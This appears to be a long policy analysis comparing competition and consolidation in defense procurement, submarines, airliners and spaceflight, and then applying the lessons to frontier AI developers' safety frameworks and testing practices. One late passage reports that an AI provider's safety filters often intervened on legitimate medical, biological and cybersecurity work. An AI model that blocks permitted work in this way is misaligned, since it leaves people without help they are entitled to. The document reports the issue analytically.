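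Among 2,283 firms that had never won such an award, winning an open competition raised the chance of a later military contract outside the small-business program by 11.4 percentage points, from an average of about 17%. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although it was worth $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for an open award. It did make firms more likely to win further small-business awards, which suggests that the program was supporting firms that specialized in winning them.

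One of the new entrants was Anduril, a military technology company founded in 2017. Its first government contract was an open award in 2019, and in 2024 the Air Force chose it over Boeing and Lockheed to go forward with a new drone.

Open competitions attracted younger firms, but that does not seem to explain the results, because the competitions also helped firms that had previously applied to the conventional program. A small-business trade group, SBTC (2022), complained that an earlier version of the study did not compare the open awards with the successful conventional program. The 2024 version compares the two directly, though only for firms near the cutoff and mostly over three to five years. It does not measure whether the resulting products were safe or reliable.

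For AI, the study suggests that a government can get new ideas without breaking up the leading companies, by paying outsiders to propose work officials had not thought of. This might suit safety research particularly well, because nobody knows which methods will work on much more capable systems, and officials who specify the solution in advance are unlikely to get a really new approach.

### The Great Engine War

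Dual sourcing means buying the same kind of product from two suppliers so that each can replace the other. The best-known military example began with faults in Pratt and Whitney's F100 engine, which powered the Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. The F100 was extremely powerful for its weight, but after it entered service in 1974, it wore out quickly and sometimes suffered a "stall-stagnation," in which the pilot had to shut down the engine and restart it in flight. This was dangerous in the twin-engine F-15 and much more so in the single-engine F-16.

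*The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm, 1993), a RAND case study, describes what followed. The Air Force and Pratt could not agree on who should pay for repairs, and the Air Force had no other supplier. General Electric, which had lost all the recent fighter contracts, used its own money to build a demonstration engine in 1975. The Air Force began funding that engine in 1979, partly as a threat to Pratt, and also paid for improvements to the F100. In 1984 it decided to divide its orders between the two companies each year. Between 1985 and 1990, the companies split the orders 51% to 49%.

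Both new engines arrived on schedule and without cost overruns. General Electric's engine eliminated stall-stagnations in its early development program. A chart in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability* (1990) rated the new engines twice as good as the old ones on reliability and ease of maintenance.

The financial savings are less certain. *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2007), testimony from the congressional audit agency GAO, put them at nearly 30% of purchase costs and 16% of operating and support costs over the first four years, or about 21% overall. But these figures compare actual costs with an earlier estimate, and nobody knows what Pratt would have charged without a rival. A later study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon, found average savings of 14.6% across past military competitions. At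 the start, dividing the orders cost more than giving them all to either company, according to GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984). The Air Force considered the extra cost worthwhile, and *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) reports that the Air Force's main goal was reliability, not a lower price.

People involved in the competition also disagreed about the warranties. The Air Force required both companies to guarantee their engines' performance in service, and General Electric offered better terms if the Air Force split its orders. Many participants told Camm the warranties were the key to success, because a company that must pay for failures has to reveal how many it expects. But participants also believed the companies would have designed the same engines without them. If so, the warranties helped the Air Force choose between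 the engines but did little to improve them.

Competition was only one reason for the improvement. Both companies modified existing engines, so the technical risk was low. The Air Force had also set up a permanent engine office in 1977, whose staff knew both companies well. Testing had also become more realistic. In the early 1970s an engine could qualify for production after 150 hours of tests, too few to reveal the damage that builds up over years of use. By the end of the decade, the Air Force was running engines through a compressed version of their whole expected life, including the throttle changes of real missions. Better tests would probably have exposed many of the F100's weaknesses even if Pratt had remained the only supplier, but having a second supplier gave the Air Force a way to make Pratt fix them.

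The improvement in testing is also relevant to AI. A model that passes a short series of questions may still fail after working as an agent for days, much as an engine that passed a 150-hour test could fail in service.

### The second engine for the F-35

Congress wanted to repeat this success with the F-35, a single-engine fighter for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. In 1996 it required the Pentagon to develop an alternative to Pratt's engine, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce designed one to fit the same aircraft. From 2007 to 2010, Congress paid for this engine even though the Pentagon kept trying to cancel it. Congress stopped the funding in 2011, and the two companies ended their work on the engine that December.

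The main disagreement was about money. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* (2012) compares three studies from 2007, all of which used the same data. They estimated how much competition would have to reduce costs to pay for the second engine:

| Study | Savings needed (%) | Savings from past competitions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | 10.3–12.3 | 21 over an engine's life |
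| Pentagon cost analysts | 25.6 | No estimate |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | 40 | 14.6 |

These percentages are not directly comparable. GAO applied the savings to both purchases and maintenance, and maintenance was $31.6 billion of the engine program's expected $53.4 billion cost. The other two figures apply only to purchases. If the companies also competed for maintenance, the institute's figure fell from 40% to 18%, the top of the 11% to 18% range it expected competition to save. The institute also estimated that the second engine would cost $8.8 billion, about twice GAO's figure. These estimates suggest that the second engine might have paid for itself, but only if the Pentagon had kept the companies competing for decades.

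All three studies found other benefits, including more responsive contractors. The institute expected F-35s to make up 95% of American fighters by 2035, so one engine fault could ground most of the fleet. The Pentagon answered that it already accepted this risk with other aircraft, that ships had little room for two sets of spare parts, and that the money could buy more planes. But when the Pentagon first proposed the cancellation, Pratt's engine had completed only a small part of its ground tests and had not yet flown, according to GAO's *Tactical Aircraft* (2006).

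The risk was real, although its consequences have so far been modest. In July 2014, after an engine caught fire during takeoff, the Pentagon grounded the entire F-35 fleet for almost two weeks. If some of the planes had used a different engine, they could probably have kept flying. The fleet was still small then, so the same failure would matter much more now.

The companies' views of competition changed with their positions. Pratt fought against engine competition for the F-15, F-16 and F-35, but it filed two protests when the Air Force chose General Electric as the only engine supplier for a new version of the F-15, according to Aviation Week's *Possible New 'Engine War' Recasts Pratt As Champion Of Competition* (2020).

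Having two suppliers is not enough if both make the same design. In the 1980s the Navy paid Pratt to build copies of a General Electric engine. Sullivan reports that General Electric became somewhat more responsive, but that officials thought the arrangement worked less well because the companies were not competing on design. A fault in the design would also have affected both companies' engines.

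### Submarine safety with two builders

The Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, relies much less on competition. It began after the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. During the submarine's last shipyard stay, workers had tested 145 joints and found about 14% substandard, but the *Thresher* went to sea with most of the others untested.

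The shipyard belonged to the Navy, so it had no shareholders and no reason to fear losing customers. But it had a schedule to keep, and no one outside the project forced it to finish the tests. A national AI project could face the same pressure to hurry, because public ownership does not by itself remove it.

The Navy's SUBSAFE program covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it surface after flooding. For each part, the builder must provide records of measurements, tests or inspections that someone else can verify. If a record is missing, the Navy treats the work as not done. Auditors check the shipyards and the submarines, and a new submarine cannot begin sea trials until the Navy has certified it. The managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a safety requirement on their own, because a separate group of engineers decides which technical solutions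 are acceptable.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost only one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. The program does not explain the whole decline, because submarines also improved in other ways and many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats.

Several shipyards built nuclear submarines when SUBSAFE began. Since the 1970s only Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News in Virginia have built them, and the safety record has continued. In 2001 the Justice Department sued to stop the two yards from coming under the same owner. The program shows that strong safety is possible with very few producers, but not that having few producers caused it.

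The Navy could impose these rules because it was an expert buyer that could reject a submarine. Its engineers understood submarines well enough to write the requirements and judge the evidence. The builders had no other customer for nuclear submarines, so they could not sell a rejected submarine elsewhere. The Navy also paid for most of the extra work, which made the builders less likely to resist. And it had a strong reason to be strict, because its own sailors would die if a submarine sank.

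With only two submarine builders, the Navy could hardly drop either of them for good, but it could hold back a particular submarine until the builder fixed it. This power is different from the ability to switch suppliers, and it matters more when there are few suppliers.

Even an expert buyer can miss fraud. From 1985 to 2017, the head of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. Suppliers' employees can falsify the records that SUBSAFE requires, so auditors need to repeat some of the tests themselves.

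### A market without a dominant buyer

The answers to the four questions are unusually favorable for submarines. The buyer's own crews bear most of the harm, the buyer has the engineers and test records to assess safety, and separate officials check the work. The answers are less favorable for weapons in general because weapons also endanger civilians, who have no influence over the purchase. Many of the Pentagon's suppliers are also hard to replace, so it worries about losing more.

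AI developers have no customer with as much bargaining power as the Navy. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic now takes in that much revenue in little more than a day. A developer that found the government's safety requirements too strict could give up the contract and sell to everyone else. Carril and Duggan found that defense mergers did not raise costs, but this is little reassurance about AI mergers, because most AI customers would have much less bargaining power than the Pentagon.

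Large businesses could act together as a demanding buyer, for example by requiring the same outside tests before they deploy a model. But they would mostly insist on protections for themselves, as the Navy did for its own crews. A dominant buyer may also want fewer safeguards, which was an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

For harm to outsiders, the closest equivalent to the Navy's power would be a regulator that could hold back a model's release until its developer provided evidence of safety. It would need engineers as good as the Navy's and a way to verify the evidence. It would also face more resistance than the Navy did, because a company that had to delay a release would lose sales to its rivals and nobody would reimburse it. Applying the same requirements to every developer would reduce that problem. SUBSAFE also had a narrow and well-understood goal, keeping water out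 of a submarine, and AI safety has no comparable goal.

Dual sourcing carries over to AI more easily. A second F-35 engine would have cost the government billions of dollars to develop, but several AI developers already exist, and many businesses already pay two of them. A hospital or government agency that wants a backup needs to pay only for testing a second model and making its software work with both. A merger between leading developers would remove one of these options.

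## Aircraft and spacecraft with many makers and with few

The Navy could refuse a submarine until its builder fixed it. Airlines have less power over aircraft makers, and since 1997 nearly all large airliners have come from Boeing and its European rival, Airbus. Aviation and spaceflight have each had periods with several American producers and periods with one, and official investigators have closely studied both industries' worst failures.

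A handful of cases cannot isolate the effect of market structure, because technology, regulation and the general level of safety also changed between cases. These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often each kind of market produces failures. They are more useful for seeing how commercial pressure and weak oversight can combine.

### The DC-10's cargo door

Around 1970, three American companies were building wide-body airliners. Boeing had the 747, and McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed were each developing a smaller three-engine jet for the same customers. McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 entered service in 1971, less than a year before Lockheed's TriStar.

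On June 12, 1972, the rear cargo door came off an American Airlines DC-10 at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold and part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the controls that ran through it. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order changes. Its *Aircraft Accident Report. American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA near Windsor* found that the latches had not engaged properly and that the design allowed the door to look closed when it was not.

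Older airliners had backup manual controls, but the DC-10 did not. Air & Space Magazine's *A Tale of Two DC-10s* describes how the captain, McCormick, had worried about this and spent hours in a simulator practicing for a total hydraulic failure. He landed safely in Detroit.

The accident was an ideal warning, because investigators understood the fault and nobody had died. The NTSB recommended changing the lock so that the handle could not close over unfastened latches, and protecting the floor against a sudden loss of pressure. A regional office of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began preparing a mandatory order. But the head of the FAA spoke to the president of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division, and they agreed that the problem did not require one, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009). The company would instead send airlines service bulletins, which it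 would treat as mandatory. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, a history from a company that sells jet flights, calls this a "gentlemen's agreement." Fifteen days after the accident, Dan Applegate, an engineering director at the subcontractor Convair, warned in a memo that cargo doors would come open again and aircraft would probably be lost.

BEA's *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines*, the French investigators' summary, describes how a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door on March 3, 1974, about ten minutes after leaving Paris for London. All 346 people aboard died. The FAA made the changes compulsory only after this crash. The victims' families sued and received compensation, but the American government did not prosecute anyone.

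Competition may help explain the private agreement, because a public order would have embarrassed McDonnell Douglas just as the TriStar was reaching airlines. But rivalry with Lockheed cannot fully explain slow repairs. In 1989, after Lockheed had left the airliner business, a cargo door opened on a United Airlines 747 over the Pacific and nine passengers died. The NTSB partly blamed Boeing and the FAA for acting too slowly after an earlier incident, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-122*.

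### The 737 MAX

Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997 and became the only American maker of large airliners. The Federal Trade Commission allowed the deal because it concluded that McDonnell Douglas could no longer compete seriously for airline orders. If it was right, blocking the merger might not have preserved a second American maker for long.

In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, and it sold very quickly. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but decided in 2011 to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the new model without simulator training, which would make it cheaper for airlines to adopt.

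The larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. A single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so most pilots did not know it existed.

The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. This arrangement is practical because the company's engineers know the design best and the FAA would need a far larger staff to do all the work itself. But these employees depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion, so they have even more to lose by being strict than New York's emissions garages did.

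The first crash, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killed 189 people. The FAA issued a directive that told pilots how to respond to the symptoms but did not mention MCAS, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. The two crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died during the recovery work in Indonesia.

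The legal penalties were larger than in the 1970s but still small for Boeing. In January 2021 it settled a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA for more than $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to airlines and only $243.6 million was a criminal fine. The Justice Department later concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the department decided to drop the prosecution in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025) reports that the judge disagreed but dismissed the case that November because the department had asked him to.

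Civil cases against Boeing continue. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* covers an August 2026 verdict for the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash. If every victim's family had won that much, Boeing would have owed about $10 billion. In July, an appeals court reversed a ruling that had let investors sue as a group over Boeing's alleged concealment of safety problems, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

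Regulators tightened their control of Boeing and then partly relaxed it. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, which led to more than a dozen lawsuits, according to Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge*. In response, the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month. In late 2025 it raised the limit to 42 and again let Boeing issue some of the safety certificates for individual new aircraft.

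### Rivalry with Airbus or the lack of an American rival

Some people blame the 737 MAX crashes on competition, because Boeing hurried to match Airbus. Others blame consolidation, because the government could not risk being strict with the country's only maker of large airliners. The most detailed source, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), supports both explanations. It resulted from an 18-month investigation with an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

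For the first explanation, the committee's staff examined competitive pressure, the marketing value of avoiding simulator training, and Boeing's refusal to slow production. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures first among the five main factors the committee found.

For the second, the staff described a history of FAA bias in Boeing's favor and blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" on regulatory capture. They also discussed how the merger with McDonnell Douglas changed Boeing's culture. This is a separate criticism, since a merger could weaken a company's engineering even if the company still had many rivals.

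Only the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing and the FAA disputed part of its account. Both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The staff answered that if an aircraft model could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules were inadequate. But even a complete and accurate account of Boeing's decisions could not show what Boeing would have done if a second American maker had been competing for the same orders.

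The FAA made its private agreement with McDonnell Douglas over the DC-10 when the United States had three makers of large airliners, so a regulator can be too lenient without depending on a single company. Boeing's importance also didn't stop the FAA from grounding the MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. By comparison, the FAA grounded the DC-10 for only about five weeks in 1979 after a crash in Chicago. However, the FAA grounded the MAX only after China and the European Union had done so. Foreign regulators had less reason to protect Boeing, and their independence may have helped more than another American manufacturer would have.

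Rivalry with Airbus therefore seems the better explanation for the hurried design, while Boeing's position at home may explain why it faced limited consequences. The Justice Department's decision to drop the case is consistent with this, because a conviction could have endangered Boeing's government contracts, but it does not prove that the contracts were the reason. Airlines could not easily punish Boeing either, because Airbus had years of unfilled orders and could not offer a quick alternative. Two companies were still enough to create a race, as in Polborn's model.

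### One crew vehicle, then two

The Space Shuttle shows that serious safety failures can happen without a commercial rival. From 1981 until its retirement in 2011, it was the only American vehicle that carried astronauts. NASA lost *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, each with a crew of seven. Seal damage in a booster rocket caused the first accident, and foam hitting the Shuttle during launch caused the second. NASA had seen both problems on earlier flights but kept flying because those missions had returned safely.

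NASA was under schedule pressure all the same. It had promised frequent flights before *Challenger*, and before *Columbia* it was trying to meet a deadline for building the International Space Station. A single national AI project could set itself similar deadlines. Because the shuttle had no substitute, the United States also went more than two years without being able to launch astronauts after each accident.

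After the Shuttle retired, NASA depended on Russian spacecraft to reach the space station. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing for its Starliner capsule and $2.6 billion to SpaceX for Crew Dragon. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) explains that NASA wanted two different systems so that it could use one if the other was late or grounded. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020, and Boeing first did in June 2024.

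That test flight was supposed to last one to two weeks. As Starliner approached the station, its thrusters failed and it temporarily lost full control of its movement. The crew docked safely, but NASA decided not to bring them home in Starliner, which returned empty that September. The two astronauts came back on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

The second supplier was therefore valuable, though it is hard to say how valuable. Starliner landed safely, so the astronauts would probably have survived a return in it. But without SpaceX, NASA would have had to risk using Starliner or ask Russia for help. NASA also replaced the missing Boeing flights cheaply, spending an extra $17 million to bring SpaceX flights forward, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's June 2026 audit, *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*.

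The larger benefit may have been protection against choosing the wrong company. The same audit found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing because of Boeing's long experience in space. If NASA could have afforded only one contract in 2014, it might well have chosen Boeing, and American astronauts might still be flying on Russian spacecraft.

Wanting two providers also created a danger. When NASA released its investigation in February 2026, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that this goal had influenced engineering and operational decisions. According to NASASpaceflight's (2026) summary, it sometimes put the program's survival ahead of safety. Central Florida Public Media (2026) reports that Isaacman saw "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" after more than 30 launch attempts, and that arguments over how to bring the crew home became unprofessional.

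A government that insists on two suppliers can come to depend on the weaker one, as it might on a national champion. NASA also chose to supervise Boeing lightly. It did not use its contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator, and it then took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap. A buyer needs enough expertise to know when a second supplier is not ready, and must be willing to go without one for a while.

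It is too early to conclude that Crew Dragon is safer than the Shuttle. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. By June 2026, SpaceX had completed 12 crewed missions for NASA without losing a crew. A vehicle as dangerous as the Shuttle would have an 84% chance of flying 12 missions without a loss.

NASA is still trying to get its second supplier. It needs one because SpaceX plans to retire Crew Dragon within a few years to concentrate on its much larger Starship, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026). Boeing's Starliner should fly with cargo in January 2027, according to Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026). Improving Starliner and certifying a new rocket, Vulcan, will cost NASA another $359 million. Starliner will eventually need Vulcan, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps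 for Starliner* (2026), but Vulcan has since failed in flight.

### The rocket merger of 2006

United Launch Alliance, which makes Vulcan, exists because the US government accepted a monopoly for the sake of reliability. In 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin, the only two companies that launched medium and heavy satellites for the government, proposed to combine their rocket businesses.

The FTC's staff opposed the joint venture on economic grounds. Moiseyev (2006), in *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation*, warned the Department of Defense of a "durable monopoly," because developing a rocket cost more than a billion dollars and took many years. Even if a newcomer such as SpaceX succeeded, the government would hesitate to trust it with satellites that each cost about $1 billion and took five years to build. The companies expected to save the government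 about $150 million a year, but the staff doubted that a monopolist would pass on much of this.

The Department of Defense still thought the merger was worth it. It argued that a single workforce would gain more practice by launching more often, and could combine the best technology of both companies. In October 2006 the FTC allowed the merger on the condition that the new company treat all satellite makers equally and protect their confidential information. The FTC did not try to restore competition in launches.

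Government policy required two separate families of rockets, so that one could fly if the other had a fault, and the merged company kept both Boeing's Delta and Lockheed's Atlas. This protected the government against a fault in one design, but not against high prices or a mistake by the shared workforce.

SpaceX objected to the merger. Its *Comments of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2006) quotes the Department of Defense's admission that, on the most negative view, the merger would "almost certainly" harm competition and raise prices in the long run. SpaceX wanted the business for itself, but it was probably right about prices. In *Senate Hearing 113-762* (2014), a U.S. senator said that the Air Force's budget for about six launches a year had grown by 60% between 2011 and 2014. SpaceNews reports a GAO estimate that the cost per launch rose 222% over two decades. The monopoly explains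 only part of the increase, because that period began well before the merger and demand for commercial launches was also weaker than expected.

The same senator called the safety record of the two rockets "remarkable," and the company lost no missions until November 2026. But both rockets were already flying before the merger, and the government paid generously for inspections and testing, so two separate companies might have done just as well.

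The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 for military launches in May 2015 (Cowing, 2015, *USAF Gives SpaceX Certification*). This was almost nine years after the FTC's decision, so the staff had been right to expect no quick relief from new competitors. One Falcon 9 exploded after launch a month later and another exploded on the ground in September 2016, so certification had not ensured reliability. The first was carrying cargo for the space station and the second a commercial satellite, so NASA and commercial customers bore much of the loss from SpaceX's early mistakes.

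In March 2017 SpaceX beat United Launch Alliance for a contract to launch a GPS satellite, with a bid of $96.5 million. An Air Force official told reporters that price had decided it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Under the old cost-plus contracts, the Air Force could examine United Launch Alliance's costs. The magazine's *GAO Urges Air Force to Adjust EELV Procurement* reports GAO's warning that fixed-price competition would leave the Air Force with much less insight into both cost and performance. A government that relies on competition to discipline AI developers should separately require the technical information it needs.

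By 2026 SpaceX had become the backup for United Launch Alliance (ULA), the former monopolist. Vulcan, which ULA developed to replace its older rockets, had a booster problem in 2024 and another in February 2026 (SpacePolicyOnline, *ULA's Vulcan Gets USSF Payloads to Orbit Despite Another SRB Anomaly*, 2026). While Vulcan was out of service, the Space Force moved six launches to SpaceX (SatNews, *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*, 2026). Vulcan flew again on November 15 and failed about ten minutes after liftoff. It was the first mission ULA had ever lost (Aviation Week, *ULA's Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time*, 2026).

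The military now depends heavily on SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer. The military has been trying to widen its choice of launch companies, and in July it let two startups, Impulse Space and Relativity Federal, compete for launches (Novelly, 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military's growing list*). The startups are unlikely to launch the heaviest satellites soon, because the military will not trust a new rocket with them until it has a record of successful flights. In 2015, GAO doubted that the American market could support two or more launch companies in the long term.

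### Who could see the danger and refuse the product

The four questions have different answers for each part of the industry:

| Question | Airliners | Crewed spaceflight | Military launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly passengers and crew | Astronauts, who accept unusual risks | Mostly the government, which loses a satellite |
| Can buyers observe safety? | Accidents, but not hidden design faults | Partly, if NASA uses its access to data | Yes, but only after many launches |
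| Does an independent authority check? | Yes, though it delegates much of the work | NASA buys the flights and also judges their safety | The military certifies the rockets it buys |
| Can customers or the government drop a failing supplier? | Only slowly | Not with the Shuttle, but NASA could set Starliner aside | Yes since 2015, mainly by using SpaceX |

In all three cases, the people at risk are the companies' customers or work for those customers, which gives the companies a stronger reason to be careful than AI developers have when their models harm strangers. Even so, two airliner disasters happened after the maker and the regulator had learned of a serious fault from an earlier accident and left the aircraft flying. It is therefore optimistic to assume, as Konwinski's argument partly does, that visible failures in AI will be self-correcting. After the accident near Windsor, outsiders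 identified the fault and recommended the right repair but could not require it.

An AI regulator could delegate some testing to developers, as the FAA does with aircraft makers, because they know their models best. It should choose or approve the testers itself, repeat the most important tests, and make sure testers can report problems without going through their managers. It should also be wary of approving a new model as a small change to an old one. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on a design the FAA first certified half a century earlier, and its most dangerous part was new software.

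## How AI developers have behaved under competition

The frontier developers have competed closely for several years, so their conduct is the most direct evidence of how competition affects AI safety. Competition has clearly weakened their promises, because two of them wrote safety policies that take their rivals' behavior into account. It is harder to tell whether competition has weakened their precautions. In 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of its training and shelved a new model, and its competitors did not clearly benefit in the following weeks.

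### Promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a company's published plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its own, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

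Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. Its conditions make it less permissive than it sounds, but OpenAI decides whether they are met. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of safety advisers makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

The framework was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied it to a new model. OpenAI has said it is revising the framework, so the clause may change.

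GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, but a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower them if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026. It now separates the precautions it plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

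The July 8, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.
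- If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers the case where a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when a company has the most reason to cut corners on safety. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it does not commit to doing so.

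Anthropic's explanation is that if careful companies stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It adds that this had not yet happened. Anthropic was blunter with journalists. Firstpost reports a statement citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and an executive quoted by Semafor saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." The newsletter writer thezvi says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word.

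These texts are the strongest evidence for a race to the bottom, because the companies wrote them and had little to gain from looking less principled. But competition is also a convenient excuse for a company that wants to grow, and a weaker promise does not always mean weaker safeguards. Anthropic's new policy keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and adds published risk reports that outside experts sometimes review.

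### Shorter tests, worried staff and impatient customers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, down from months. The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI's safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4, and describes a system of automated tests supplemented by more detailed reviews. Automation can cover more in less time, so a shorter review is not necessarily worse, but people still need time to look for problems that nobody thought to write a test for.

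Employees have described the pressure more openly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a July 2026 petition asking for an international way to slow development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." Their view deserves weight because they work in the industry. However, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, so the signatories weren't quite speaking against their employers.

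Customers have sometimes pushed for fewer safeguards. 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, mentions users who disliked the safety limits on Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June. In September Anthropic introduced versions that interfere less. Axios's *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that these intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity.

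This resembles the New York garages, whose customers wanted lenient inspections. But many of the interventions had blocked legitimate work, and a more accurate filter could intervene less without letting more dangerous requests through. Anthropic's figures count interventions, not harmful answers, so we can't tell from them whether the filter became more accurate or more lenient.

Another of the September changes is more encouraging, because competition produced a better way to monitor for safety while protecting customers' privacy. Anthropic had at first required businesses to let it store their data so it could check for misuse, and customers complained. OpenAI previewed a monitoring system that didn't store the data, and Anthropic then introduced a very similar one.

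### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He sees a similar effect at times with customers and the media. He accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real" and that his strategy has a drawback, because it works best when Anthropic is ahead, which speeds up the whole field.

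The hiring part of Amodei's account is plausible. Good AI researchers are scarce, and they can judge a developer's precautions much better than most customers can. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2026, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, thinks more would have left if OpenAI had not paused some training in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Researchers can exert this pressure only if they have somewhere else to go, which is an argument for keeping at least two or three developers. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and in this account he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them.

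Safety frameworks are probably the best example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI wrote most of its own framework that December. GovAI notes that such frameworks later became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Exceptions that depend on what rivals do have also spread, and both companies now have them.

A more recent example is letting outside evaluators work inside a company. Anthropic committed to this in the fall of 2026, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The timing fits Amodei's argument. But OpenAI might have done the same without Anthropic's example, because the White House accord had recommended similar steps in the meantime and OpenAI had its own security failures to address.

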